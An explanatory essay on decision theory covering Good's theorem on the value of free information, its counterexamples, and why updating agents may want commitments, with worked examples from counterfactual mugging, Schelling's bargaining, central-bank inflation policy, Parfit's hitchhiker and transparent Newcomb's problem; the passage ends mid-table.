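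The theorem doesn't require the observation to be certain. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves used a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey to extend it to agents whose evidence only shifts their probabilities, as when someone glimpses a barometer in poor light and isn't sure what it shows. The assumption of a single prior is harder to drop. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele showed that Good's result does not carry over to agents with imprecise probabilities, given the plausible existing theories of how such agents choose.

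### When it pays not to look

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz argues that the theorem's conclusion, as usually stated, is false, and that the proof relies on hidden assumptions about the effects of looking. In one of his examples, adapted from Bradley and Steele, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography prefers the novel for its suspense. If she reads a summary that reveals the villain, she will want the biography instead, so she sensibly doesn't read it.

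Wheeler reports the standard reply to such examples, that the information isn't free. The summary spoils the reader's suspense, and once we count that loss the exception disappears. This seems right about the novel, but Schwarz points out a further difficulty. Learning who the villain is differs from merely supposing that he is the butler. If the butler did it and the reader doesn't know, she will still enjoy the book. Her knowing spoils it, so we have to include that knowledge in the description of what she observes. The possible observations then no longer cover every case, since a reader who hasn't looked at the summary doesn't know who the villain is. But Good's proof averages over observations of which exactly one is true whether or not the agent looks.

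The remaining examples involve predictors. In one, an agent chooses between a black box and a white box and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected it not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent initially thinks the two predictions equally likely. A CDT agent that doesn't look takes the white box, which is worth $1 to it on average. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor expected this and takes the black box. Judged beforehand, that choice is worth only 50 cents, so the agent would do better not to look. The weather has nothing to do with the boxes, but the agent learns something about their contents from the fact that it looked.

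In another example, an agent does better by choosing without evidence than by following it. A psychologist puts $1 in whichever box she thinks the agent would take if it had no evidence about where the money is. Her predictions are reliable, so an agent that simply chooses can expect $1. Someone else offers the agent a note naming the box with the money, which the agent thinks is 90% likely to be correct. A follower of CDT that reads the note will take the box it names and can expect only 90 cents. The proof fails here because it equates the value of choosing without looking with the value of the best single act. If the agent has no idea which box it will take, each box considered separately is worth about 50 cents, although choosing between them is worth $1.

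EDT has an exception too. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken into account how the agent would respond to this offer. An agent that follows EDT and looks will take both boxes whatever it sees, because it is no longer uncertain about the contents. Looking is therefore strong evidence that the box is empty, so EDT recommends taking only the opaque box without looking.

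Despite Schwarz's examples, the theorem still holds for the farmer and the investor, whose payoffs don't depend on whether they look. But the examples do show that "free" has to mean more than "without a fee". Looking must not affect how probable each answer is, and if a given answer is true, each act must be equally good whether or not the agent knows it. Schwarz derives these two conditions for a version of the theorem that covers both CDT and EDT. He still needs further assumptions, including one that rules out the psychologist case.

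### Refusing information and wanting a commitment

An agent that chooses without looking follows a policy of doing the same thing after every observation. Refusing information is therefore a crude kind of commitment. When looking itself changes nothing, we can express the relation exactly. Let π* be the best policy ex ante, π_D the policy the agent will follow if it looks and then decides, and *c* the best single act without looking. Then

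EU(π_D) − EU(c) = [EU(π*) − EU(c)] − [EU(π*) − EU(π_D)].

The left side is what the agent gains by looking. The first bracket is what it would gain by looking if it could also fix its policy. This is never negative, because doing *c* after every observation is an available policy. The second bracket is the value of commitment. If it is zero, the gain from looking can't be negative, and Good's theorem follows. An agent refuses free information when the second bracket is larger than the first.

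Suppose again that the project is good with probability 0.9, but that the investor overreacts to bad news. After an unfavourable report, she will think the project is good with probability 0.4, although the conditional probability is 0.69, and she will decline. Judged by her probabilities before the report, her expected payoff is then 0.72 × $100 − 0.02 × $100 = $70, compared with $80 if she invests without reading. If she foresees this, she will pay up to $10 either to avoid the report or to commit to investing whatever it says.

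But an agent can want a commitment without having any reason to avoid information. In the earlier example, the project is equally likely to be good or bad. If the investor is so distrustful that even after a favourable report she thinks the project is good with probability only 0.45, she will never invest, and her expected gain is zero whether or not she reads the report. A commitment to invest if the report is favourable and not otherwise would be worth $30 to her. Refusing to read the report can't replace that commitment, because the policy she wants depends on whether the report is favourable.

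Galanis (2021) studied this connection in a broader class of preferences over money that need not follow expected utility. He found that, for an agent deciding alone, requiring information to have positive value is equivalent to one direction of dynamic consistency.

### Why update at all?

Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency "the primary justification for Bayesian updating". On this view, an agent updates because doing so leads to choices it would have endorsed in advance, whereas people often treat updating as part of what it means to be rational. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, formalized the connection between dynamic consistency and updating by deriving both expected utility and Bayesian updating from axioms about an agent's preferences before and after it learns something.

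Besides dynamic consistency, this literature relies on consequentialism, which Galanis defines as the requirement that an agent's preferences after an observation not depend on its past actions, on payoffs it has forgone or on events that did not occur. The investor with a favourable report satisfies this requirement if she ignores what would have happened after an unfavourable one. In her original problem she can safely do so, because her act does not affect the unfavourable branch. With the backer who pays $80, ignoring that branch costs her $10 by her ex ante standard.

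Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, posed the question in the title of a 2009 post, *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?* When the sum splits by observation, an agent has a good reason to update, because it gets the results of the best policy with far less work. Suppose the investor reads ten reports, each favourable or unfavourable. A policy specifies whether to invest after each of the 1,024 possible combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a 309-digit number. If she updates, she only has to compare investing with not investing after the combination she sees.

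When the sum doesn't split, the same shortcut can lead her away from the best policy. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a version of counterfactual mugging in which an agent that updates refuses to hand over $10 after one result of a fair coin toss, although a policy of handing it over would have earned $100 after the other result. UDT instead evaluates responses from the prior. By the ex ante standard, it can therefore do better than updating only when some assumption of the proof fails.

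*The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a LessWrong post that compares many decision theories, suggests that failures of coherence tend to cluster around three features: how the agent treats branches it did not reach, whether it re-solves the problem after learning something, and whether its surroundings respond to its whole plan. The proof's assumptions divide the cases more finely.

| Assumption | A case in which it fails |
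|---|---|
| Utilities stay constant | Present bias; Ulysses and the Sirens |
| The agent maximises expected utility | Aversion to ambiguity |
| It updates by conditional probability | The investor who overreacts to bad news |
| It does not forget | An agent that can't recall what it observed |
| It can combine acts freely across observations | A contract that requires the same act after every report |
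| Its acts do not change payoffs after other observations | Counterfactual mugging; the backer who pays $80 |
| Its acts do not change the probability of observations | The analyst who releases reports selectively |
| An act has the same expected utility in advance and at the time | CDT in Newcomb's problem |
| Looking changes no payoffs (for Good's theorem) | The summary of the crime novel |

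## The standard argument: an agent that updates would pay to be bound

The best-known argument that updating gives an agent a reason to commit starts from counterfactual mugging. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced the case on LessWrong with a request for $100 and a possible reward of $10,000. Demski and colleagues use smaller sums, which make the arithmetic easier.

A predictor who always tells the truth and always predicts correctly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she predicts whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives the agent $100 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules and will never meet her again. It cares only about money and values each dollar equally.

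| | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$10 | $100 | $45 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45. Once the agent has seen heads and updated, it gives tails a probability of zero. Paying now costs $10 and brings nothing, so an agent that follows CDT or EDT refuses.

The case violates the payoff half of branch separability but not the other half, since the coin is fair whatever the agent does. If *a* is what the agent does when asked, then

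EU(π) = 0.5 × u(a, heads) + 0.5 × u(a, tails).

Here the same act appears in both terms of the sum, whereas in the investor's original problem each act appeared in only one. Refusing adds $5 to the heads term and subtracts $50 from the tails term, but after seeing heads the agent considers only the heads term.

The same structure can arise without a predictor that has extraordinary powers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent game in which Alice draws a high or low card and may show it. She would like to keep a high card secret. She seems to have every reason to show a low card, but if she always does, anyone who knows how she plays can tell that a hidden card is high. Hiding a low card leaves her worse off at the time, but a policy of doing so helps her when she draws a high one.

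### The argument, step by step

Suppose the agent hears about the game before the predictor has begun to study it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The agent foresees that it will refuse if the coin lands heads.
2. It now ranks refusing below paying, by $45.
3. It can commit itself now to paying.
4. So it will buy such a commitment at any price below $45.
5. So a procedure that pays after heads without any commitment would serve it better than the one it has.

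The price in the fourth step follows arithmetically from the earlier steps. If the commitment costs $44, paid in advance, the agent ends up $54 poorer after heads and $56 richer after tails. The average gain is $1, so the agent buys the commitment, despite an even chance of losing more than five times what the predictor would ask for. A risk-averse agent's maximum price would be lower.

#### Foreseeing the choice

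Nesov deliberately gave the agent no foresight. It learns about the game only when it hears how the coin landed, so it has no chance to commit. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post about a related case on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that an EDT agent needs both a full understanding of the situation and an opportunity to commit before it learns the crucial information.

The agent must also predict its own behaviour correctly, since a naive agent that wrongly expects to pay will see no point in buying a commitment.

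An agent that doesn't know which problems lie ahead can still commit to act, in any future problem, as it would have committed itself to act if it had known about that problem today. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a LessWrong post from 2023, calls the result "Son of X", where X is the theory the agent followed when it made the commitment. The promise to pay in counterfactual mugging is then only one part of the general commitment, and the agent must multiply the value of that promise by the chance that the problem ever arises. If that chance is one in a thousand, the promise is worth 4.5 cents.

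Some problems reward an agent for being disposed to refuse. In reply to Nesov, who called his predictor Omega, a reader proposed "No-mega", who gives money to an agent only if it would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega also gives $100, and the agent thinks it will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth $45 × (1 − *p*), and a policy of refusing is worth $100 × *p*, so committing to pay is worth $45 − $145*p* more than refusing. At *p* = 0.1 that is $30.50. If *p* is above 9/29, or about 31%, the agent is better off without the commitment. Another reader calculated the same threshold for stakes in the same ratio.

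Someone else in that discussion pointed out that the agent needn't promise money to everyone who asks, only to Omega in exactly the situation described. This guards against swindlers but doesn't help with No-mega, who rewards refusal in that same situation. The agent therefore needs probabilities for the problems it may face as well as for the coin. *Embedded Agency* counts this as a limit on UDT, because UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all the possible situations.

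#### Preferring to pay

The ranking in the second step depends on how far the agent trusts the forecast. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *r* about both those who would pay and those who would refuse. Paying is worth $50r − $5, since the agent loses $10 after heads and has a chance *r* of collecting $100 after tails. Refusing is worth $50 × (1 − r), because the predictor sometimes rewards a refuser by mistake. The difference is $100r − $55, so the commitment has positive value when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and at 90% it is worth $35. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes it as a common misconception that such problems arise only with perfect predictors.

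The ranking also depends on the agent believing that the coin is fair. An agent with earlier evidence about how the coin would land might value the two policies differently.

#### Finding a commitment

Nesov suggested a contract with a third party, under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses to pay the predictor. If the predictor asks for only $10, a $15 penalty is enough to make the agent pay after heads. The predictor foresees this and rewards the agent after tails. The agent never incurs the penalty, so the contract costs only the fee for drawing it up. In *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, the agent similarly puts $1,001 in escrow and gets it back only if it leaves the $1,000 box behind.

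A contract like this still leaves the later self a decision to make, though an easier one. Schwarz uses "committing" for something stronger, which turns the later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. In counterfactual mugging, either kind of binding is worth $45.

An agent that can't buy a commitment still fails the test of dynamic consistency, because the test assumes that the agent could fix any policy for free. In practice, commitments can be costly or hard to arrange. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this as a reason to prefer a procedure that doesn't need them. The theory it proposes tells an agent to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act.

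#### Replacing the procedure

The last step moves from buying a commitment to wanting a different procedure. This requires that the predictor respond only to what the agent would do. If she rewarded only people with signed contracts, an agent that paid without one would get nothing after tails. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming "policy fairness", which means that a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. In an extreme example of unfairness from Yudkowsky and Soares, a predictor rewards only agents who follow the rule of always choosing the alphabetically first act, which makes that rule look excellent. Counterfactual mugging is fair in this sense, since anyone who would pay after heads gets $100 after tails, whatever their reasons.

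The argument doesn't show that UDT is better than other procedures that pay. A resolute chooser who had settled on paying before the toss would collect the same $45 on average, and so would someone who gave $10 to any stranger who asked. Both would act differently from a follower of UDT in other problems, and an agent choosing a procedure for life would have to consider how each procedure does in those problems too.

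### Who objects to the refusal

The self that refuses to pay after heads does not regret refusing. It keeps its $10 and correctly believes that it would have gained nothing by handing the money over. It is also glad that it never bought a commitment.

If the coin lands tails, the agent has more reason to be unhappy. One of Nesov's readers imagined Omega apologising and explaining that it would have handed over the money, but had simulated the agent and found that it would refuse. The agent may then wish it were a different sort of agent, but it can't regret refusing, because nobody has asked it for anything.

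| When the agent considers the matter | Value of having committed to pay |
|---|---|
| After heads | −$10 |
| After tails | $100 |
| Before the toss | $45 |

The earlier self objects to refusing after heads. Its figure of $45 is the average of the other two because it doesn't yet know which result it will see. Unlike in cases of present bias, the earlier and later selves have the same tastes. They also understand the rules equally well, and differ only in the probability they give to tails, which is 0.5 for the earlier self and zero for the later one.

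The earlier self wants to overrule the later one even though it expects the later self to see heads only if the coin has landed heads. The later self will be right that tails didn't happen, but by ignoring the tails branch it will forfeit $100 there to save $10 in the heads branch.

### How long the agent wants to commit

So far, the agent has heard about the game before the predictor has studied it. Suppose instead that it hears later. The predictor first scans the agent and makes a copy to find out what the agent would do. She then tosses the coin, and finally the agent learns how it landed. CDT and EDT agents stop valuing a commitment at different points, and we can calculate what it is worth to each of them at each stage.

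Let *x* be the probability that the copy pays if the agent commits, and *y* the probability that the copy pays if the agent doesn't. An agent that commits loses $10 after heads and has a chance *x* of receiving $100 after tails. An agent that leaves itself free will refuse after heads, and has a chance *y* of receiving the $100. Before the coin is visible, a commitment to pay is therefore worth

[0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × x × $100] − [0.5 × y × $100] = $50 × (x − y) − $5.

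Before the scan, CDT and EDT agents agree that *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. The copy will inherit any commitment the agent has made, so committing is worth $45.

After the scan, the two agents value the commitment differently. The CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect the copy, so *x* equals *y*. Committing would then give it an even chance of losing $10 without making the reward any more likely. The EDT agent treats its own decision as evidence about the copy's. If it is certain that the two will match, *x* − *y* is still 1 and the commitment is still worth $45. It stops wanting to commit only if it sees heads.

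| What a commitment to pay is worth | Before the scan | After the scan, coin unseen | After seeing heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a CDT agent | $45 | −$5 | −$10 |
| To an EDT agent | $45 | $45 | −$10 |

A negative figure is the amount the agent would pay to avoid an imposed commitment. The value of commitment at that point is zero, because the agent can leave its choice open.

Soares and Fallenstein found the same reversal in a game between an agent and its exact copy. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and an agent that defects while the other cooperates receives more than 2. A CDT agent that can alter itself before the copying will make itself cooperate. If it can alter itself only after the copying, it makes no change and defects. In a related blackmail case, they conclude that a CDT agent might pay a significant sum to avoid an alteration that would have protected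 it.

Whether the coin has landed doesn't in itself matter to either agent. A CDT agent would still commit after the toss, as long as it hadn't seen the result and the predictor hadn't yet scanned the agent. Instead of scanning the agent, the predictor might use a record of its childhood or, if the agent is a computer program, its original code. A CDT agent may then have lost its chance to commit before it first thought about the problem.

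The time of the forecast also matters for general commitments. Suppose the agent became a "Son of X" last year, but the predictor made her forecast a year before that. According to *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Son of CDT refuses to pay, because its change of procedure can't have caused the forecast. Son of EDT can still pay, because the change was evidence of what the predictor had already forecast. So a CDT agent that can replace its procedure won't necessarily choose one that pays in every counterfactual mugging.

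#### What the EDT agent has to believe

The EDT agent wants to commit after the scan only if *x* − *y* is greater than 0.1. It may have reason to doubt that the difference is this large, because the predictor made the copy before anyone offered the agent a commitment, and the copy may never receive such an offer when she runs it. In that case, the agent's decision to sign may be little evidence of whether the copy would pay.

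An agent may have a further reason for doubt if it already knows the inclinations it shares with the copy, because its decision may then provide no additional evidence about what the copy will do. The philosopher Ellery Eells used this kind of reasoning, known as the "tickle defence", to reconcile EDT with CDT in cases where they seem to disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it yields a version of EDT that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If *x* equals *y*, such an agent would value the commitment at −$5 after the scan, just as a CDT agent does.

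#### Which one am I?

Both rows of the table also assume that the agent is sure it isn't the copy. But the predictor might learn what the agent would do after heads by giving the copy the same experience, so that the copy also seems to see heads and hear a request for $10.

Suppose the agent has apparently seen heads and gives probability *s* to being the copy, and that if it is the copy, it wants the original to have the $100. Paying is then worth $100s − $10 × (1 − s), which is positive whenever *s* is greater than 1/11. If *s* is one half, paying is worth $45, and even a CDT agent that has made no commitment will pay.

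This is a different argument for the same act, with its own difficulties. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* observes that it subtly conflicts with the assumption that the predictor is honest, since she would be telling the copy that the coin had landed heads when it had landed tails. She might also run a copy with altered goals, which would choose as the original would but not care about the original's money.

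### From committing to paying

Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that in Newcomb's problem, an agent should commit to taking one box if it can do so before the prediction is made. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* reports the same agreement about committing to resist blackmail, and separates this from the question of which act is rational for someone who has made no commitment.

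That question remains for the agent in Nesov's version, which learns about the game and the result of the toss at the same time. Nesov asked whether giving up the money for a purely counterfactual benefit could be "an example of winning".

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had committed. They defend this by saying that agents that behave this way get more of what they want. In Newcomb's problem, the person who leaves the $1,000 behind usually walks away with a million, and in Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller who pays the driver was rescued because he was someone who would pay. But the agent that pays in counterfactual mugging has gained nothing and never will. Paying brings better results only on average over both outcomes of the coin flip, and the dispute is about whether an agent that has seen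 heads should still use that average.

Committing is also different from acting as if one had committed. As Schwarz understands commitment, a committed agent's later self makes no decision. Even if it is wise to commit to an act, it may not be wise to choose that act when the decision is still open. Ulysses was right to have his men tie him up, but this doesn't settle what he should do if the ropes break.

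One of Nesov's readers tried to make paying seem more natural with a story about a lottery. Only two tickets are left, and one will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys you one for $100, and it loses. Should you pay him back? Some readers thought so, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others replied that you have a continuing friendship with Bob and want people to do you such favours in future. Bob also might not have withheld a winning ticket from someone who wouldn't have repaid him for a losing one. These differences may explain much of the story's appeal, because Nesov's agent has no friendship to protect and will never meet Omega again.

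Philosophers also disagree about whether to blame a procedure for losses that a commitment would have prevented. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) argue that if a decision rule leads agents to disaster only when they can't bind themselves, this doesn't count against the rule. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) argues that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and should be rejected. If the principle is right, the $45 that Nesov's agent forgoes on average doesn't count against updating.

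An agent might have a reason to pay that doesn't depend on commitment. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that a general commitment gives an agent no reason to pay if it was "born into" the problem and had no earlier chance to commit. Such an agent could still have a reason to spend the $10 if it cared intrinsically about what happens in the world where the coin landed tails. But the agent in the standard argument cares only about the money it will actually have, and whether that agent should pay is still an open question. Some causal decision theorists hold that it can rationally buy the commitment beforehand and can also rationally refuse to pay if it never had the chance to commit.

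## Commitment when others act on a forecast of your choice

In counterfactual mugging, the agent wants a commitment because a predictor rewards people who would pay. That predictor is hypothetical, but people often forecast each other's choices and act on the forecasts. A lender guesses whether a borrower will repay, and an employer guesses whether a union will strike. An agent with stable preferences and correct beliefs can still gain by binding itself in these situations, because a commitment changes what other people expect and therefore what they do.

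### Threats

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows what it is worth to him, she has no reason to believe him when he says he won't go higher. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that makes him forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, so he would walk away. A seller who would rather have $16,000 than keep the house has to accept.

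The penalty has to be large enough. If it were only $3,000, the buyer would still be willing to pay up to $17,000. A seller who held out for that price would get it, and the buyer would spend the full $20,000, including the penalty.

Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he later recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself.

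The bet is useless unless the seller knows about it, and she may be able to undo it. Schelling noted that she could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refused. He would collect nothing from a sale at that price, so he has good reason to accept. The buyer can guard against this by betting with so many people that she can't negotiate with them all. The bet still hurts him if she has already bound herself to a price of $19,000.

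Threats are hard to make believable because carrying one out usually hurts both sides. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observed that nations have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the time came to act. One of his bargaining examples suggests that negotiators can address this by making themselves unable to back down. Before wage talks, union officials stir up their members so that management can see that the officials couldn't accept less than $2 an hour even if they wanted to.

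To see what the officials gain, suppose that management offers either $2.00 or $1.60, and that the union can accept the lower offer or strike. The payoffs, in dollars per hour of work, might be these:

| | Union | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Management offers $2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Management offers $1.60, union accepts | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| Management offers $1.60, union strikes | 1.20 | 0.10 |

If management believes that the union would strike over $1.60, it offers $2.00. Neither side could then do better by changing only its own strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But the union's threat to strike is empty, because if management did offer $1.60, the union would lose 40 cents an hour by striking.

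The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter condition, subgame perfection, which rules out empty threats. It requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame, which is a part of the game that begins at some later point, whether or not the players expect to reach it. We can solve a short game like this one by working backwards. The union would accept a low offer, so management makes one and the union gets $1.60.

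The union would therefore pay up to 40 cents an hour to bind itself to strike over a low offer. It would never have to strike, because a management that saw the commitment would offer $2.00. The union observes management's offer, and how it would respond to a low offer affects whether it receives one, which violates branch separability. Subgame perfection describes players who take the best act available at each point, so it predicts what happens when nobody can commit, but it doesn't imply that nobody would want to.

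### A central bank that people understand

In bargaining, a commitment helps one side at the other's expense. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather Than Discretion* (1977) that governments need commitments even when they are trying to do what the public wants. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, give a simple model of the problem, in which the central bank's aims reflect those of a typical member of the public. The bank tries to minimise

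loss = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ),

where π now stands for inflation rather than a policy, πᵉ is the inflation that people expect, and *a* and *b* are positive. The first term is the cost of inflation, which rises faster as inflation gets higher. The second is the benefit of having more inflation than people expected. Surprise inflation can bring unemployment down, and it reduces the real value of what the government owes. The United States had about $1 trillion of public debt in 1981, so each 1% of surprise inflation wiped out about $10 billion of it.

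Under discretion, the bank chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations, so it treats those expectations, πᵉ, as fixed. A small increase in inflation raises the harm from inflation at the rate aπ and the benefit from surprise at the rate b. The bank therefore raises inflation until aπ = b, or π = b/a. But people understand the bank's aims and can do the same calculation, so they expect b/a as well. Nobody is surprised, the benefit disappears, and the loss is (a/2)(b/a)² = b²/(2a).

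A bank that can bind itself knows that people will expect whatever rule it adopts. Since π and πᵉ will be equal, only the cost term remains, and the best rule is zero inflation with a loss of zero. The value of commitment is therefore b²/2a. With a = 0.5 and b = 2, the figures are as follows:

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 4% | 4% | 4 |
| Binding rule | 0% | 0% | 0 |
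| Broken promise of zero inflation | 0% | 4% | −4 |

The last row shows why the bank can't solve the problem by announcing zero inflation. If people believed the announcement, the bank would do better to break its word. Barro and Gordon stress that the public also benefits from the surprise, so the temptation doesn't come from peculiar tastes on the bank's part.

The bank is in much the same position as a follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem. Whatever people expect, the bank's loss is 4 lower with 4% inflation than with zero inflation, just as taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the forecast. A bank that reasons this way ends up with a loss of 4 when it could have had none.

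A reputation can partly replace a commitment. Barro and Gordon suppose that the bank sets inflation repeatedly. People trust its announced rule as long as inflation in the previous period was what they expected. If it wasn't, they expect the bank to set inflation at its discretion for one period, and then they trust it again. Breaking a rule of zero inflation gains the bank 4 now and loses it 4 in the next period. Since the bank gives the next period less weight, it would break the rule, and people know this.

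The bank may still be able to keep to a less ambitious rule. If a loss in the next period counts 0.6 times as much as a loss now, the lowest inflation the bank can credibly promise is 1%, because at that level cheating reduces the current loss by 2.25 and increases the next period's loss by 3.75, which counts as 0.6 × 3.75 = 2.25 now. The loss under this rule is 0.25 in each period, which is much lower than 4, but the bank would still accept an added loss of up to 0.25 a period in exchange for a binding rule of zero inflation.

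Economists still treat policy by surprise and policy by commitment as separate problems. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) work out the best path of interest rates for a central bank that surprises the public in every period, and for one that announces the path in advance and is believed. When they apply the method to American policy in 2006 and 2007, the bank that relies on surprise needs large surprises several periods in a row. They concede that this makes it less credible that the public would keep being surprised.

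### A ride out of the desert

Reputation does not help people who will never deal with each other again. The philosopher Derek Parfit described such a case in 1984, which decision theorists now call Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller with no money on her is stranded in the desert. A driver stops, but he will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him there. She is entirely selfish, nobody can enforce a promise, and the driver is good at reading faces.

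Suppose rescue is worth $10,000 to her, the fare is $100, and the driver predicts her choice correctly with probability *q*, whether or not she would pay.

| | Driver takes her | Driver leaves her | Expected value in the desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay | $9,900 | $0 | $9,900 × q |
| She would refuse | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 × (1 − q) |

Being a payer is better if 9,900*q* is greater than 10,000(1 − *q*), so *q* must exceed 10,000/19,900, or about 0.5025. The driver only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If he is right 90% of the time, a payer can expect $8,910 and a refuser $1,000, so the traveller would spend up to $7,910 to bind herself to pay. The driver must be more accurate if the fare is higher, and at $5,000 he would have to be right more than two thirds of the time.

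When the traveller gets to town, she sees the choice differently because she has been rescued whatever she does next. Paying would leave her with $9,900 and refusing with $10,000. Under both CDT and EDT, she should refuse, since she already knows that the driver took her. A driver who correctly predicts her refusal leaves her in the desert.

She observes that she has reached town. The probability of this observation is *q* if she would pay and 1 − *q* if she would refuse, so the probability half of branch separability fails. The payoff half holds, because if the driver leaves her she gets nothing, whatever she would have done in town. In counterfactual mugging, the probability half holds and the payoff half fails.

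The investor with the report could ignore the probability of her observation, because it was the same for every act. Here the traveller in town compares $9,900 with $10,000, but the first figure should be weighted by *q* and the second by 1 − *q*.

### Newcomb's problem with glass boxes

Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's if both boxes are transparent. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) traces this version to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. Seeing the million corresponds to arriving in town, and the $1,000 to the fare.

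If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The second term covers cases where the predictor wrongly leaves the second box empty and the agent takes the $1,000. An agent that would take both boxes can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. But once the agent sees the million, leaving the $1,000 would only make it $1,000 poorer, so an agent following either CDT or EDT takes both boxes.

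In the original problem, a follower of EDT has no use for a commitment because it takes one box anyway. With transparent boxes, it would pay up to $979,010 to commit itself, and it wants to do so until it sees what is in them. Oesterheld and Conitzer explain that its commitment is evidence about the contents only until then. A follower of CDT stops wanting to commit itself earlier, when the predictor makes her forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be hypocritical for defenders of EDT to condemn CDT for this reversal when EDT has one too.

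### What a follower of CDT would turn itself into

The traveller and the agent with glass boxes change their minds after seeing something. In the original Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT wants to commit itself before the forecast but not after it, although it sees nothing new in between. So a follower of CDT could have a reason to bind itself even if it never had to update.

Suppose such an agent can freely rewrite its own decision procedure on 1 June, and so become the "son of CDT" mentioned earlier. Two predictors, each right 99% of the time, will offer it Newcomb's boxes in July. The first examined the agent on 31 May, and the second will examine it on 2 June. The agent rewrites its procedure to take only one box from the second predictor, because it can still influence that examination. It will still take both boxes from the first predictor, whose examination it can no longer influence.

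Son of CDT therefore treats the two offers differently in July, even though they have the same boxes, sums and forecast accuracy.

The rewriting would also come too late to change the second predictor's forecast if she relied on old records of the agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes an extreme case in which the forecast is based on the agent's DNA at birth. CDT then recommends taking both boxes from every standpoint the agent could have after birth.

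This limit could matter in any real version of the problem. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that someone could stage Newcomb's problem with present-day technology, because the predictor would only need to use statistical patterns in how people choose. The predictor might consider a participant's age, grades or place of birth. To the extent that the forecast rests on such facts, a follower of CDT gains little from a commitment, because committing doesn't change them.

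Neal defends taking both boxes in these realistic cases. He insists that participants must have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since thinking beforehand might influence the forecast. For the same reason, a follower of CDT who considers the problem before the predictor examines them may have good causal grounds for resolving to take one box, if the resolution will last and the predictor can detect it.

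As in counterfactual mugging, a CDT agent might also cooperate with the predictor because it suspects it is a simulation, but that reason doesn't depend on an earlier commitment.

### Plans that CDT may choose but not carry out

In Newcomb's problem, the forecast is the event that separates the two views. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2021) examines a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which the predictor has finished before the agent makes either of two choices, and the agent learns nothing relevant between them. CDT's recommendation still depends on whether the agent makes the choices together or one at a time.

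The agent first faces a small Newcomb's problem. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Before anyone opens the box, the agent must bet on the forecast. A bet that the forecast was accurate wins $25 if right and loses $75 if wrong. A bet that the forecast was inaccurate wins $75 if right and loses $25 if wrong.

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz gives the agent a third option at the first stage, which is to toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor always foresees what the agent chooses, including a choice to toss the coin, but she can't foresee how the coin lands. The table gives the total payoff from both stages, averaged over heads and tails when the agent tosses the coin.

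| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accurate | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on inaccurate | $75 | $75 |
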